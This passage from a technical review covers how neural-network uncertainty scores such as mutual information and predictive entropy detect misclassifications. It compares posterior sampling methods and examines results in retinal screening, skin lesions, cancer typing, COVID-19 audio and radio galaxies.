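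Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other methods on 125 datasets and found it effective and robust. The other methods included the maximum probability and entropy of a single network but not mutual information, so the comparison doesn't show how RED would do against a score based on disagreement. RED also has to learn from known mistakes in the classifier's training and validation data, and a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly makes few mistakes on them.

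Another trained detector, ConfidNet, uses a second neural network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, it had a lower (better) AURC than the maximum probability from dropout on CAMELYON (5.04 against 6.93). It was worse on the other five datasets, including CIFAR-100 (72.7 against 67.0) and iWildCam (143 against 52.6). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and so left fewer errors undetected overall.

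The extra training that a detector requires sometimes helps even if the detector isn't used. Jaeger and colleagues obtained the best results for a convolutional network on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN by training it with Deep Gamblers and then using the averaged maximum probability instead of that method's abstention output. On CIFAR-100, this gave an AURC of 66.3, compared with 89.8 for the abstention output.

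Mucsányi and colleagues included two trained detectors on ImageNet, one that predicts the classifier's loss and one that predicts whether its answer is correct, but neither stood out. Only two evidential networks, which learn a distribution over class probabilities directly, had a considerably better AUROC. They were less accurate classifiers, however, and lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy.

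## How the method of sampling the posterior changes the scores

Mutual information nearly matched predictive entropy at flagging misclassifications in Schweighofer and colleagues' deep ensembles but did clearly worse in several dropout networks. Both scores depend on the posterior samples, and the amount and pattern of disagreement among those samples vary with the sampling method.

### How each method draws its samples

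Monte Carlo dropout needs extra forward passes but no extra training. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training discourages overfitting and how far the samples spread. Tuning the rate for accuracy therefore also changes mutual information. The sampled networks share many of their weights, so their predictions are highly correlated.

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. This doubles the number of parameters, because each weight now has a mean and a width. Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the distribution over all the weights and the posterior. A low-rank version writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^{\top}$ of two thin matrices and gives Gaussians to the entries of $A$ and $B$ instead. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and factors with 25 columns, that means 50,000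 Gaussians instead of a million, and the weights vary together because they share factors.

The last-layer Laplace approximation can be applied to a network after ordinary training, without retraining it. It measures how sharply the training loss rises as the last layer's weights move away from their trained values, then fits a Gaussian distribution over those weights that is narrow in the directions where the loss rises steeply. It leaves out all uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

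A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, memory and storage of a single network. Five is the usual number, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns from adding more.

Markov chain methods move through the space of weights step by step, and with unlimited steps they would visit each region in exact proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the loss to make long moves, while Langevin methods add noise to ordinary training steps, which makes them practical for larger datasets. In practice, these methods are slow and sensitive to settings such as the step size.

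### One solution or several

Training from different random starting points usually produces different solutions, separated by regions of high loss. Dropout, a single Laplace approximation and the usual variational methods sample around one solution, while each member of a deep ensemble is a different solution.

Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, and that on input B from the worked example one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.21, 0.79). Sampling both gives a predictive entropy of 0.673 nats and a mutual information of 0.388. A method that samples tightly around the first solution gives about 0.056 and 0. Around the second it gives about 0.514 and 0. Predictive entropy is too low in both cases, but mutual information disappears altogether. The general rule is

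$$\text{mutual information}=\text{disagreement between solutions}+\text{average disagreement around each solution}$$

Methods that stay at one solution miss the first term. An ordinary ensemble has one member per solution and misses the second.

Results from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of the weights late in training, are evidence that the first term matters. SWAG samples around one solution and is weak at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg report that combining SWAG samples from several separately trained networks closes much of the gap to deep ensembles. An ensemble whose members share most of their weights may have little diversity. The members of BatchEnsemble, which differ only by small multiplicative changes to shared weights, made nearly identical predictions. Deep ensembles also outperform other methods by less once the individual members are well calibrated.

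### Dangerous misses in retinal photographs

Toure and Stephens tested how much the best score depends on the sampling method. They pooled 39,970 photographs of retinas from three public collections and sorted them into four grades of diabetic eye disease. The two milder grades count as safe, and the two more severe grades count as critical because they require treatment. When splitting the data, they kept each patient's photographs together.

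The miss rate is the share of critical photographs that the system labels as safe, counting only the photographs it keeps. The score is the average miss rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The main network used low-rank variational inference and 30 forward passes per photograph.

They also designed a score that looks only at the critical grades:

$$C_k=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k},\qquad \text{score}=\max_{k\,\text{critical}}C_k$$

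$C_k$ is class $k$'s share of the second-order approximation to mutual information. Dividing the variance by $\mu_k$ matters because a probability with mean $\mu_k$ can't have a variance above $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$. The most severe grade had an average probability of about 0.06, so its variance can't exceed 0.056 however much the samples disagree, whereas its $C_k$ can reach 0.47. Scores based on the undivided variance of the critical grades had areas of 0.606 and 0.650, no better than entropy.

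A further score looks for samples that move probability back and forth between a safe grade $i$ and a critical grade $j$:

$$\sum_{i\,\text{safe}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{critical}}\sqrt{C_iC_j}\,\max(0,-r_{ij})$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two grades' probabilities across passes. It is negative when one rises as the other falls.

| Score | Variational inference | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
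|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.639 | 0.268 | – |
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Largest critical $C_k$ | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Safe–critical exchange | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

With variational inference, mutual information clearly beats entropy, and the class-specific score reduces the area by another 35%. With dropout, entropy clearly beats mutual information, and the class-specific score loses its advantage. In the ensemble, the class-specific score does worse than plain mutual information.

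With nothing withheld, the variational network labels 655 of the 1,777 critical test photographs as healthy, a miss rate of 37%. Withholding photographs at random would leave that rate unchanged, so the areas in the first column show that both entropy and mutual information do worse than chance. Seven in ten photographs show healthy eyes, and the network often labels a diseased eye as healthy with high confidence. Entropy withholds many critical photographs that the network classifies correctly but less confidently, and keeps the confident misses.

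However, the miss rate doesn't count the benefit of sending a withheld critical photograph to a doctor. At 80% coverage, the reported rates imply about 413 dangerous misses with entropy, 401 with mutual information and 390 with the class-specific score. These counts are much closer than the areas suggest.

When errors of all kinds are counted, the order of the scores reverses even with variational inference. At 80% coverage, accuracy was 84.6% with the maximum probability, 84.2% with entropy, 83.8% with mutual information and 82.7% with the class-specific score. Mutual information also did poorly at separating correct from incorrect labels in the most severe grade. It averaged 0.026 nats on photographs the network labelled correctly and 0.024 on those it labelled healthy.

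Toure and Stephens attribute the change of ranking under dropout to skewed samples. Their skewness check passed for only 22% of photographs in the most severe grade, compared with 63% under variational inference. Skewness can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also changed in the ensemble, where the check passed for 85%. The systems in the columns also differ in more than their sampling method. The dropout network was a separate, non-Bayesian one with dropout only before its last layer, and the ensemble members started from a shared set of partly trained weights.

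The benefit of the class-specific score doesn't depend on the approximation behind it. Toure and Stephens also summed the probabilities of the safe grades and of the critical grades separately in each pass, then computed exact mutual information for the two groups. With variational inference, this gave an area of 0.284, which tied with the class-specific score. They left the exact version out of the main comparison partly because it returned invalid values when a group's probability was close to 0 or 1. Treating $0\log0$ as zero, as in the standard entropy calculation, should prevent this.

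Summing $C_k$ over all classes gives a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This score separated Japanese characters from clothing pictures with an AUROC of 0.735, against 0.724 for mutual information, and newborns from adult intensive-care patients with 0.815, against 0.802. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs. In the hospital data, using only the class for death lowered the AUROC to 0.740, so a score for one dangerous class is a poor general detector of unfamiliar inputs.

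### Label noise and frozen networks

In another experiment, Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and measured uncertainty on a clean test set. As in de Jong and colleagues' label-shuffling test, the noise should raise expected entropy and leave mutual information roughly alone. They summarised the result as a ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{relative change in mutual information}}{\text{relative change in expected entropy}}$$

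$R$ is 0.01 if noise doubles expected entropy and raises mutual information by 1%, and 1 if noise doubles both. The table gives the range of $|R|$ over the five noise levels for low-rank variational inference.

| Data and training | Ratio for mutual information |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, whole network Bayesian | 0.005–0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, whole network Bayesian | 0.009–0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained network with a Bayesian last part | 0.74–1.83 |

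Mutual information barely changed with the noise when a distribution over all the network's weights was learned during training. With a frozen pretrained network, it rose about as fast as expected entropy, and faster at low noise levels. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout and full-rank variational inference had average ratios of about 0.1, worse (higher) than the low-rank method's but far lower than the frozen network's.

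Toure and Stephens conclude that freezing causes the problem. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen network was a ResNet and the other was a small three-layer convolutional network. Noisy labels carry less information about the right weights, so a correct posterior should widen somewhat, and the ideal ratio is therefore not exactly zero.

Training the whole network doesn't keep every kind of label noise out of mutual information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler swapped half the labels between two of six DNA-binding proteins. Mutual information rose for the two affected classes, even though no part of any network was frozen. A systematic swap between two classes may be easier to memorise than random noise, and different posterior samples may memorise different parts of it.

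### Whether different methods flag the same inputs

The genomics study compared how dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles respond to different sources of uncertainty and checked whether they agree about which inputs are uncertain. The researchers trained all three to similar accuracy where possible and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They used 100 passes for dropout and variational inference and ten members for the ensembles. They scored uncertainty by the standard deviation of a class's probability across those passes or members, which in this study ranks inputs much as mutual information does.

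On DNA and RNA sequences, the sampling methods mostly agreed. With one label per sequence, the median Kendall's tau between two methods ranged from 0.51 to 0.78, which means they put 76% to 89% of pairs of sequences in the same order. On real RNA data, any two methods shared 69 to 88 of their 100 most uncertain samples per class, but only 42 to 58 for the two proteins with swapped labels.

The methods no longer agreed when the task was to identify types of blood cell from gene activity. On balanced data, dropout's ranking had a tau of 0.12 with variational inference and −0.12 with the ensemble. The dropout network was 98% to 99% accurate, yet the standard deviation for a typical cell was 0.14 to 0.22. The scores were probably high because the network's layers had only ten units each and a dropout rate of 0.3, so every pass removed a large part of the network. Dropout's uncertainty was still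 concentrated on misclassified cells, so a score can help find errors even when it agrees poorly with other methods.

The methods' results also differed when one cell type became rare. After the researchers cut its training examples from 2,673 to 587, the typical standard deviation on predictions of that type rose about 48-fold with variational inference and 2.3-fold with the ensemble, but didn't change with dropout. On the RNA data, where they made the common classes more common, the ensemble's predictions became more confident for every class, including the one that was now relatively rare.

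Variational inference was less reliable than ensembling. When sequences could have several labels, one of its five runs on balanced data had an accuracy of 65%, compared with 92% to 95% for the other four. Ensemble accuracy varied by less than three percentage points.

### Dropout on ImageNet

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, the study of 523 image classifiers, tested dropout with 30 passes per image on eleven of them, all from the MobileNet and VGG families. For all eleven, the entropy of the averaged predictions gave a lower AUROC for detecting errors than the ordinary network's maximum probability. The drop ranged from 0.7 points for the large MobileNetV3 (86.9 to 86.1) to 2.3 points for a version of VGG11 (86.2 to 83.9). Accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points.

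The test changed both the sampling and the score. Entropy did worse than the maximum probability on most of Jaeger and colleagues' datasets even with the same dropout samples, so the switch to entropy may account for part of the drop in performance. The result still shows that adding dropout passes and taking the entropy, a very common method, can be worse than leaving both the sampling and the score unchanged. But on Jaeger and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, averaging over dropout passes and keeping the maximum probability helped considerably.

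### Shrinking mutual information in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks showed less disagreement, even though they can fit the same data in more ways. They varied the width of simple networks and the amount of training data, and computed mutual information from ten-member ensembles and from dropout. On MNIST, wider networks had lower mutual information at every training set size. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low in large networks trained on little data, where they had expected it to peak.

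The amount of training data can affect how well mutual information detects errors. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on plenty of images, misclassified test images had clearly higher mutual information than correctly classified ones. With few training images, the mutual information distributions of the two groups nearly coincided.

Fellaji and Pennerath do not settle the cause. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network itself behaves like an ensemble. If we group networks into teams of $M$ and average the predictions within each team, mutual information measures only the disagreement between teams. Averaging divides the variance by $M$, so mutual information falls roughly in proportion. On input B, teams of ten would reduce it from 0.388 nats to about 0.03. The disagreement within teams still exists, but it now contributes to expected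 entropy. Predictive entropy stays the same because the overall average does.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups of networks grew larger, mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply, and its AUROC for distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images slowly declined. The evidence for single networks is less direct. Wider networks trained on MNIST had lower mutual information at similar accuracy, and splitting large vision models into varied sub-models recovered some of the missing disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that these observations might have other explanations.

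One possible explanation for the collapse is the theory of infinitely wide networks. Under this theory, as Kirsch describes it, training leads to the same function from any random start. Kirsch calls the connection speculative. But under the theory, trained networks still vary with their random start unless their initial outputs are zero, so it doesn't by itself predict a complete collapse.

Insufficient training may explain part of the small-data result. Fellaji and Pennerath trained their simple networks for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the networks trained on small datasets received few weight updates. De Jong and colleagues trained longer and saw no such dip. It is also unclear whether larger networks should disagree more, because extra parameters add ways to represent a function, but the trained networks may still compute similar functions.

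Mutual information can be lower without ranking inputs any worse. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks had lower mutual information but a slightly higher AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing. However, a threshold chosen on a small network would fail on a larger one, because the larger network's scores are lower.

### Bayesian fine-tuning of pretrained classifiers

Few people have the compute to train five copies of a large pretrained model, so recent work samples only the weights of a small trainable addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. Bayesian versions put a distribution on $A$ and $B$.

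Laplace-LoRA fits a bell curve around the finished correction. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets out, the logits for an input $x$ then follow

$$z\sim\mathcal N\big(f(x),\,J\Sigma J^{\top}\big),\qquad \Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's logits, $J$ describes how they change with the trainable weights, $F$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Once a program has computed $J$, each further sample requires only a random draw.

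The formula also shows that choosing a larger $\lambda$ directly lowers mutual information by reducing disagreement. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), a value of $10^8$ makes the spread negligible. The paper offers a way to choose $\lambda$ before fine-tuning. For the language model RoBERTa-large, this method takes at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning takes 30 to 40 minutes.

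Other methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two variational methods, BLoB and ScalaBL. BLoB puts independent Gaussian distributions on one of the thin matrices, and ScalaBL samples in a space with only as many dimensions as the correction's rank. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) describes Bayesian LoRA as still resource-intensive and compresses the space further. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tunes vision transformers while encouraging the ensemble members to differ, because members that share a backbone tend to be too similar.

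The reported benefits vary. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds noise that adapts to each input and reports better accuracy as well as good calibration. On a regression task, predicting an electronic property of porous materials, its uncertainty correlated more strongly with error than a LoRA ensemble's did. Results from regression are only weak evidence about entropy or mutual information. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) fitted a Laplace approximation to the last part of a fine-tuned BERT language model, drew about 30 samples per question, and found only a modest effect.

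The problem Toure and Stephens found with a frozen network could also affect all these methods, because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed too. But LoRA corrections can be added to many layers, so they may represent more uncertainty than a Bayesian last layer. Repeating the label-noise test on a fine-tuned model would show whether its mutual information responds to noise in the same way.

### Choosing a method and a number of samples

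- Measure the ordinary network's maximum probability first. All eleven ImageNet classifiers ranked their errors better this way than by dropout entropy.
- If the budget allows several training runs, train five networks from different starting points. The genomics study found the ensemble's ranking stable from five members, in line with the diminishing returns that Gillis and Trappenberg report.
- Thirty dropout passes are a reasonable start. Fellaji and Pennerath got the same results with 10 and 30, but they looked at averages over whole test sets, and the scores of single inputs are noisier. Running the test set twice shows how many inputs cross the threshold by chance.
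- Check which layers have dropout switched on. In the genomics study, dropout in a single layer gave scores near zero on sequence data.
- Train a variational network from several random starts and compare the accuracies, since one genomics run in five failed badly on one task.
- With a frozen network, don't take high mutual information as proof that more data would help. In Toure and Stephens's test it rose with label noise as well.
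- When some mistakes are much worse than others, test class-specific scores with the sampling method that the finished system will use. The largest critical $C_k$ worked best for retinas among the main scores under variational inference, but under dropout its area was more than twice that of the safe–critical exchange score.
- Set the threshold again after any change to the sampling method or the size of the network, since the scale of mutual information can change as much as it did between Turkoglu and colleagues' two ensembles.

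## Results in medicine and the sciences

Withholding uncertain predictions has made classifiers of retinal photographs, skin lesions and tumour samples more accurate on the remaining cases, but often most of the withheld predictions were correct. In a large study of COVID-19 and voice recordings, the benefit disappeared once the researchers corrected for how they had recruited the participants.

### Retinal screening

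In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained dropout networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. They used 35,126 retinal photographs for training and 53,576 others for testing, and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the disease probability across dropout passes.

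The network was about 87% accurate at detecting any retinopathy. Excluding the 20% of photographs with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, while excluding a random 20% left it at 87%.

The table gives the diagnostic AUC, the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 photographs used only for testing.

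| Test data | Disease to detect | None withheld | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Any | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | Worse than mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Worse than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

These results are better evidence for mutual information than for predictive entropy. With two classes, the variance approximation to mutual information is $\sigma^2/(2\mu(1-\mu))$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the disease probability. Leibig and colleagues show one photograph that the network correctly called healthy ($\mu=0.36$, $\sigma=0.14$) and one that it wrongly called diseased ($\mu=0.68$, $\sigma=0.27$). Mutual information is roughly 0.04 nats for the first and 0.17 for the second, so it flags the mistake. Predictive entropy is 0.65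 nats for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it ranks the correct prediction as slightly more uncertain.

The systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes a similar study of retinal tomography scans. The standard deviation was higher for false positives than for true positives with both dropout and variational inference.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) turned referral into an open benchmark. It warns that researchers who rely on a popular collection of small datasets end up favouring methods that don't suit large applications. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the benchmark to more sampling methods, a larger network and two realistic changes in the data:

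- **Country.** The network trains on 35,126 photographs from the United States and classifies 2,929 from India, which come from different patients and equipment and are noisier.
- **Severity.** The network trains on eyes with at most moderate disease and classifies 3,524 with severe or proliferative disease, the two worst grades.

Band and colleagues refer the photographs with the highest predictive entropy to an expert and measure performance on the rest. They repeat this at every referral rate, for photographs similar to the training data, photographs that differ from it, and a mixture of both. In the severity test, every photograph shows sight-threatening disease, so every error is a missed case. Band and colleagues expect a good network to classify most of these eyes correctly but with more uncertainty, since severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease. With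 only two classes, predictive entropy gives the same uncertainty ranking as maximum probability, so the benchmark compares ways of sampling the network rather than uncertainty scores.

Results on public benchmarks may not carry over to clinical data. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (Akram, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Jaskari and colleagues compared nine Bayesian networks on both kinds of data. Entropy-based scores helped with two-class problems on the public datasets but not necessarily with five grades of disease on the clinical data. A score more closely tied to the classifier's expected loss generalised better.

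Akram and colleagues' own referral results can't be used as evidence. They report that their dropout network was 98.2% accurate with all data retained, 95.3% with 70% retained and 93.7% with half retained. They treat this as a sign of good uncertainty estimates, but withholding uncertain cases should raise accuracy if the uncertainty score is useful. The figures also can't all come from a single test set, because if the retained half is 93.7% accurate, accuracy on the whole set can't exceed 96.9%, even if every withheld prediction is right.

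In newer retinal work, Toure and Stephens (2026) found that the best score for avoiding dangerous misses changed with the sampling method.

### Skin lesions

Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, trained and tested a classifier on 10,015 close-up photographs of seven kinds of lesion. They kept a fifth of the photographs for testing, with no lesion appearing in both the training and test sets. Averaging ten dropout passes raised accuracy from 81.35% to 83.59%. When they withheld the 25% of photographs with the highest predictive entropy, accuracy on the rest was 90%, and it reached 95% when they withheld 40%.

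According to the paper's discussion section, however, 20% and 25% were enough. Other figures in the paper support a larger share. At one threshold, 95% of the accepted predictions were correct and the system flagged over 80% of all errors. The missed errors made up 5% of the accepted photographs but less than 3.3% of all photographs, so the system must have accepted less than 66% of them and withheld more than a third.

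Mobiny and colleagues also estimated how well the network would do in a team with a dermatologist. With a dermatologist who is right 80% of the time, the team reaches almost 90% accuracy when the network refers about 35% of photographs to the dermatologist. The network does better alone than with a beginner who is right 60% of the time because, according to the reported accuracies, it is right about 66% of the time even on the 40% of photographs it is most uncertain about. No dermatologist took part, and the estimate assumes that doctors are as accurate on the referred photographs as on ordinary ones, although the referred ones are probably harder for people too.

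Withholding high-entropy predictions did not help with melanoma, the most dangerous lesion in the set, or with dermatofibroma, a rare benign one. For both, a statistical test found no clear difference in entropy between correct and incorrect predictions. Average entropy was also generally higher for lesion types with fewer training photographs, so an entropy threshold partly selects rare types, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

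### Cancer types from gene activity

In *EpICC*, Joshi and Dhar (2022) classified tumours into 31 cancer types using the activity of 103 genes. They trained a network by variational inference on 80% of 10,013 tumour samples and ran it 500 times on each remaining sample. Their uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted class's probability.

In one study, researchers withheld every prediction whose variance exceeded the average for correct predictions on the training data. This raised accuracy from 93.67% to 97.68% but discarded about 40% of the samples. The threshold was probably so strict because it came from training examples, on which networks tend to be more certain.

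For two cancer types, correct predictions had a higher average variance than incorrect ones. One was rectal cancer, which the network labelled as colon cancer almost 48% of the time. Joshi and Dhar suggest that such confusions arise because the organs are close together, which could contaminate samples, and because the rarer type has few samples.

The softmax may help explain why the variance is misleading here, because the same variation in the logits changes a probability much more near one half than near 1. If the logit gap between two classes varies by 0.5, a probability of 0.50 varies by about 0.12, but one of 0.95 varies by only about 0.02. For the same logit variation, a network that gives the correct answer, "rectal", a probability just above one half will therefore have a higher variance than one that gives the wrong answer, "colon", a probability near 1.

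The other exception was papillary kidney cancer. Over 95% of the samples the network assigned to this type belonged to it. If the average for wrong predictions covers only the few samples wrongly given this label, one or two unusual cases could have reversed the order.

Withholding uncertain predictions also did little to improve results for oligodendroglioma, a brain tumour that the network could barely recognise. Its F1-score rose only from 0.07 to 0.14.

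Joshi and Dhar's preferred method keeps every sample and adjusts the probabilities instead. For each cancer type, it fits a straight line relating the log-odds of the prediction to the square root of its variance, then uses the slope to correct the probability. They report 97.83% accuracy with this method, but because it changes the network's answers, the result doesn't show how well variance identifies the ones to withhold.

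### COVID-19 in voice recordings

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested whether software can detect an infection from the sound of a person's voice, cough or breath. They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive in a laboratory. They computed both predictive entropy and mutual information for one of their classifiers, a dropout network.

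In one study, researchers first split the participants at random into training and test sets. Their Bayesian neural network was 77% accurate on recordings of a spoken sentence. When they kept only the fifth of the test data with the lowest predictive entropy, accuracy rose to 93%. Accuracy also rose steadily as they lowered the threshold on mutual information.

They then built matched datasets with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in each group. In the matched test set, people in each group had the same gender, age band, recruitment source and reported symptoms. On the matched data, neither score identified a more accurate subset. The network's diagnostic AUC was 0.634, compared with 0.834 on the random split. A lack of training data doesn't explain the low AUC, because a network trained on about five times as many unmatched people did no better on the matched test set (0.623).

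The difference comes from recruitment. Many participants had taken a test because they felt ill, while others came from a survey that tested people regardless of symptoms. The table shows how strongly this recruitment linked symptoms to infection.

| Group | Infected, share of all participants | Not infected, share of all participants | Infection rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recruits, with symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% | 66% |
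| All recruits, no symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% | 3% |
| Matched test set, with symptoms | 46.5% | 46.5% | 50% |
| Matched test set, no symptoms | 3.5% | 3.5% | 50% |

If a network trained to detect COVID-19 learns only whether someone sounds ill, it can still predict "not infected" for everyone who sounds well and, among all recruits, be right about 97% of the time. Predictive entropy is about 0.12 nats for these people, compared with 0.64 for those who sound ill. Keeping only the low-entropy predictions therefore greatly improves accuracy, although the network has learned nothing specific to COVID-19.

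A random split preserves this shortcut in the test set, so the uncertainty score appears to work. The score correctly measures how well the shortcut predicts each person's infection status. But in the matched test set, half of the people without symptoms are infected, so the same confident predictions about them would be right only half the time. Mutual information doesn't flag these errors either when the posterior samples agree on the shortcut.

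Training on matched data removes the shortcut but leaves little other signal for the network to use. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the network did not adequately learn a causal link between the sounds and the infection. In a simulated general population, a model that used reported symptoms and basic personal details predicted infection better than their best audio classifier, with an AUC of 0.757 against 0.733.

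### Radio galaxies

Astronomers sort many radio galaxies into two types, according to whether the jets of matter from the central black hole are brightest near the centre or near the ends. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022) trained networks by variational inference on 584 images, tested them on 104, and compared four priors over the weights.

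To measure calibration, they rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, grouped the images by score, and compared the average score in each group with twice its error rate. They doubled the error rate because random guessing between two classes is wrong half the time. The last three columns give the calibration error, where lower is better.

| Prior | Classification error | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Expected entropy |
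|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 14.5% | 30.5% | 21.9% | 25.5% |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 12.9% | 19.9% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Laplace | 11.6% | 9.7% | 16.4% | 10.8% |
| Mixture of two Laplace distributions | 17.3% | 21.0% | 26.1% | 17.7% |

A Laplace prior, which favours weights near zero, gave the lowest error in every column. Mutual information was the best calibrated of the three scores under the Gaussian prior and the worst under both Laplace priors.

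This measure is weak evidence of how well the scores rank errors, and entropy's calibration error would not be zero even with perfect probabilities. An image with a true 10% chance of error has an entropy of 0.325 nats, or 0.47 on the rescaled range, but twice its error rate is only 0.20. The test set is also small, with about 12 errors under the best prior. Mohan and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from the differences in classification error.

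They also had to reduce the prior's influence on training to a hundredth of normal, because accuracy otherwise stayed around 55%. This change should make the samples agree more, so the mutual information in the table doesn't come from the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

More encouragingly, all three scores were higher on average for 49 galaxies that astronomers had labelled without confidence, and higher still for 30 hybrids that look like a different type on each side. But the network misclassified one galaxy with a predictive entropy of only 0.10 nats and a mutual information of 0.02. That galaxy has extra bright spots, and its label is somewhat ambiguous.

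### Newer scores against the plain softmax

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tests whether newer methods detect errors better than an ordinary network's maximum predicted probability. It compares nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The alternatives include dropout, a Laplace approximation, SWAG, ensembles of three networks and the trained detector ConfidNet, but not mutual information.

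None of the eight alternatives consistently beat the plain softmax. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other architectures, leaving out the three methods that needed the most extra training, and got the same result. They trained the networks with the same dropout rate throughout, even when they switched dropout off for testing, so training differences did not distort the comparison between dropout and the baseline. The scores were still useful for detecting errors, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset.

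Ensembles did improve the classifiers' accuracy, which an AUROC for detecting errors doesn't measure. On the abdominal scans, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.1%, which removes about a fifth of the errors without withholding any predictions.

For the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold so that 20% of healthy validation cases were classified as diseased, and they left out dropout entropy. Entropy is unsuitable for flagging errors when the threshold isn't 0.5. If a system calls every image with a disease probability above 0.2 diseased, a diagnosis at a probability of 0.21 has a 79% chance of being wrong and an entropy of 0.51 nats. At 0.50, the chance of error falls to 50%, but the entropy rises to 0.69 nats. Entropy therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order, while the probability of the chosen class ranks them correctly.

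Bernhardt and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Leibig and colleagues, who found that referring cases by an ordinary network's softmax output did not consistently improve performance, while referring them by dropout uncertainty did. But the two studies measured different things. Leibig and colleagues measured diagnostic AUC on the photographs that were not referred, and this AUC can fall even when accuracy rises. If a network refers many diseased eyes that it ranked correctly but with low confidence, the diseased eyes it confidently missed make up a larger share of those that remain. Bernhardt and colleagues measured how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to the task of flagging errors.

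### What separates the successes from the failures

The reported accuracies are enough to calculate how many errors and how many correct predictions each study flagged. The retinal figures are approximate, and the COVID-19 row is for the random split.

| Data | Withheld | Error rate before | Error rate after | Share of errors caught | Withheld predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
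| Retinas (Leibig and colleagues) | 20% | 13% | 10% | 38% | 75% |
| Skin lesions (Mobiny and colleagues) | 25% | 16.4% | 10% | 54% | 64% |
| Skin lesions (Mobiny and colleagues) | 40% | 16.4% | 5% | 82% | 66% |
| Cancer types (Joshi and Dhar) | 40% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 (Coppock and colleagues) | 80% | 23% | 7% | 94% | 73% |

An accurate classifier makes few errors, so withholding many of its predictions mostly discards correct ones. To find one mistake, a reviewer would have to check about eight withheld samples in the cancer study and three in the skin study.

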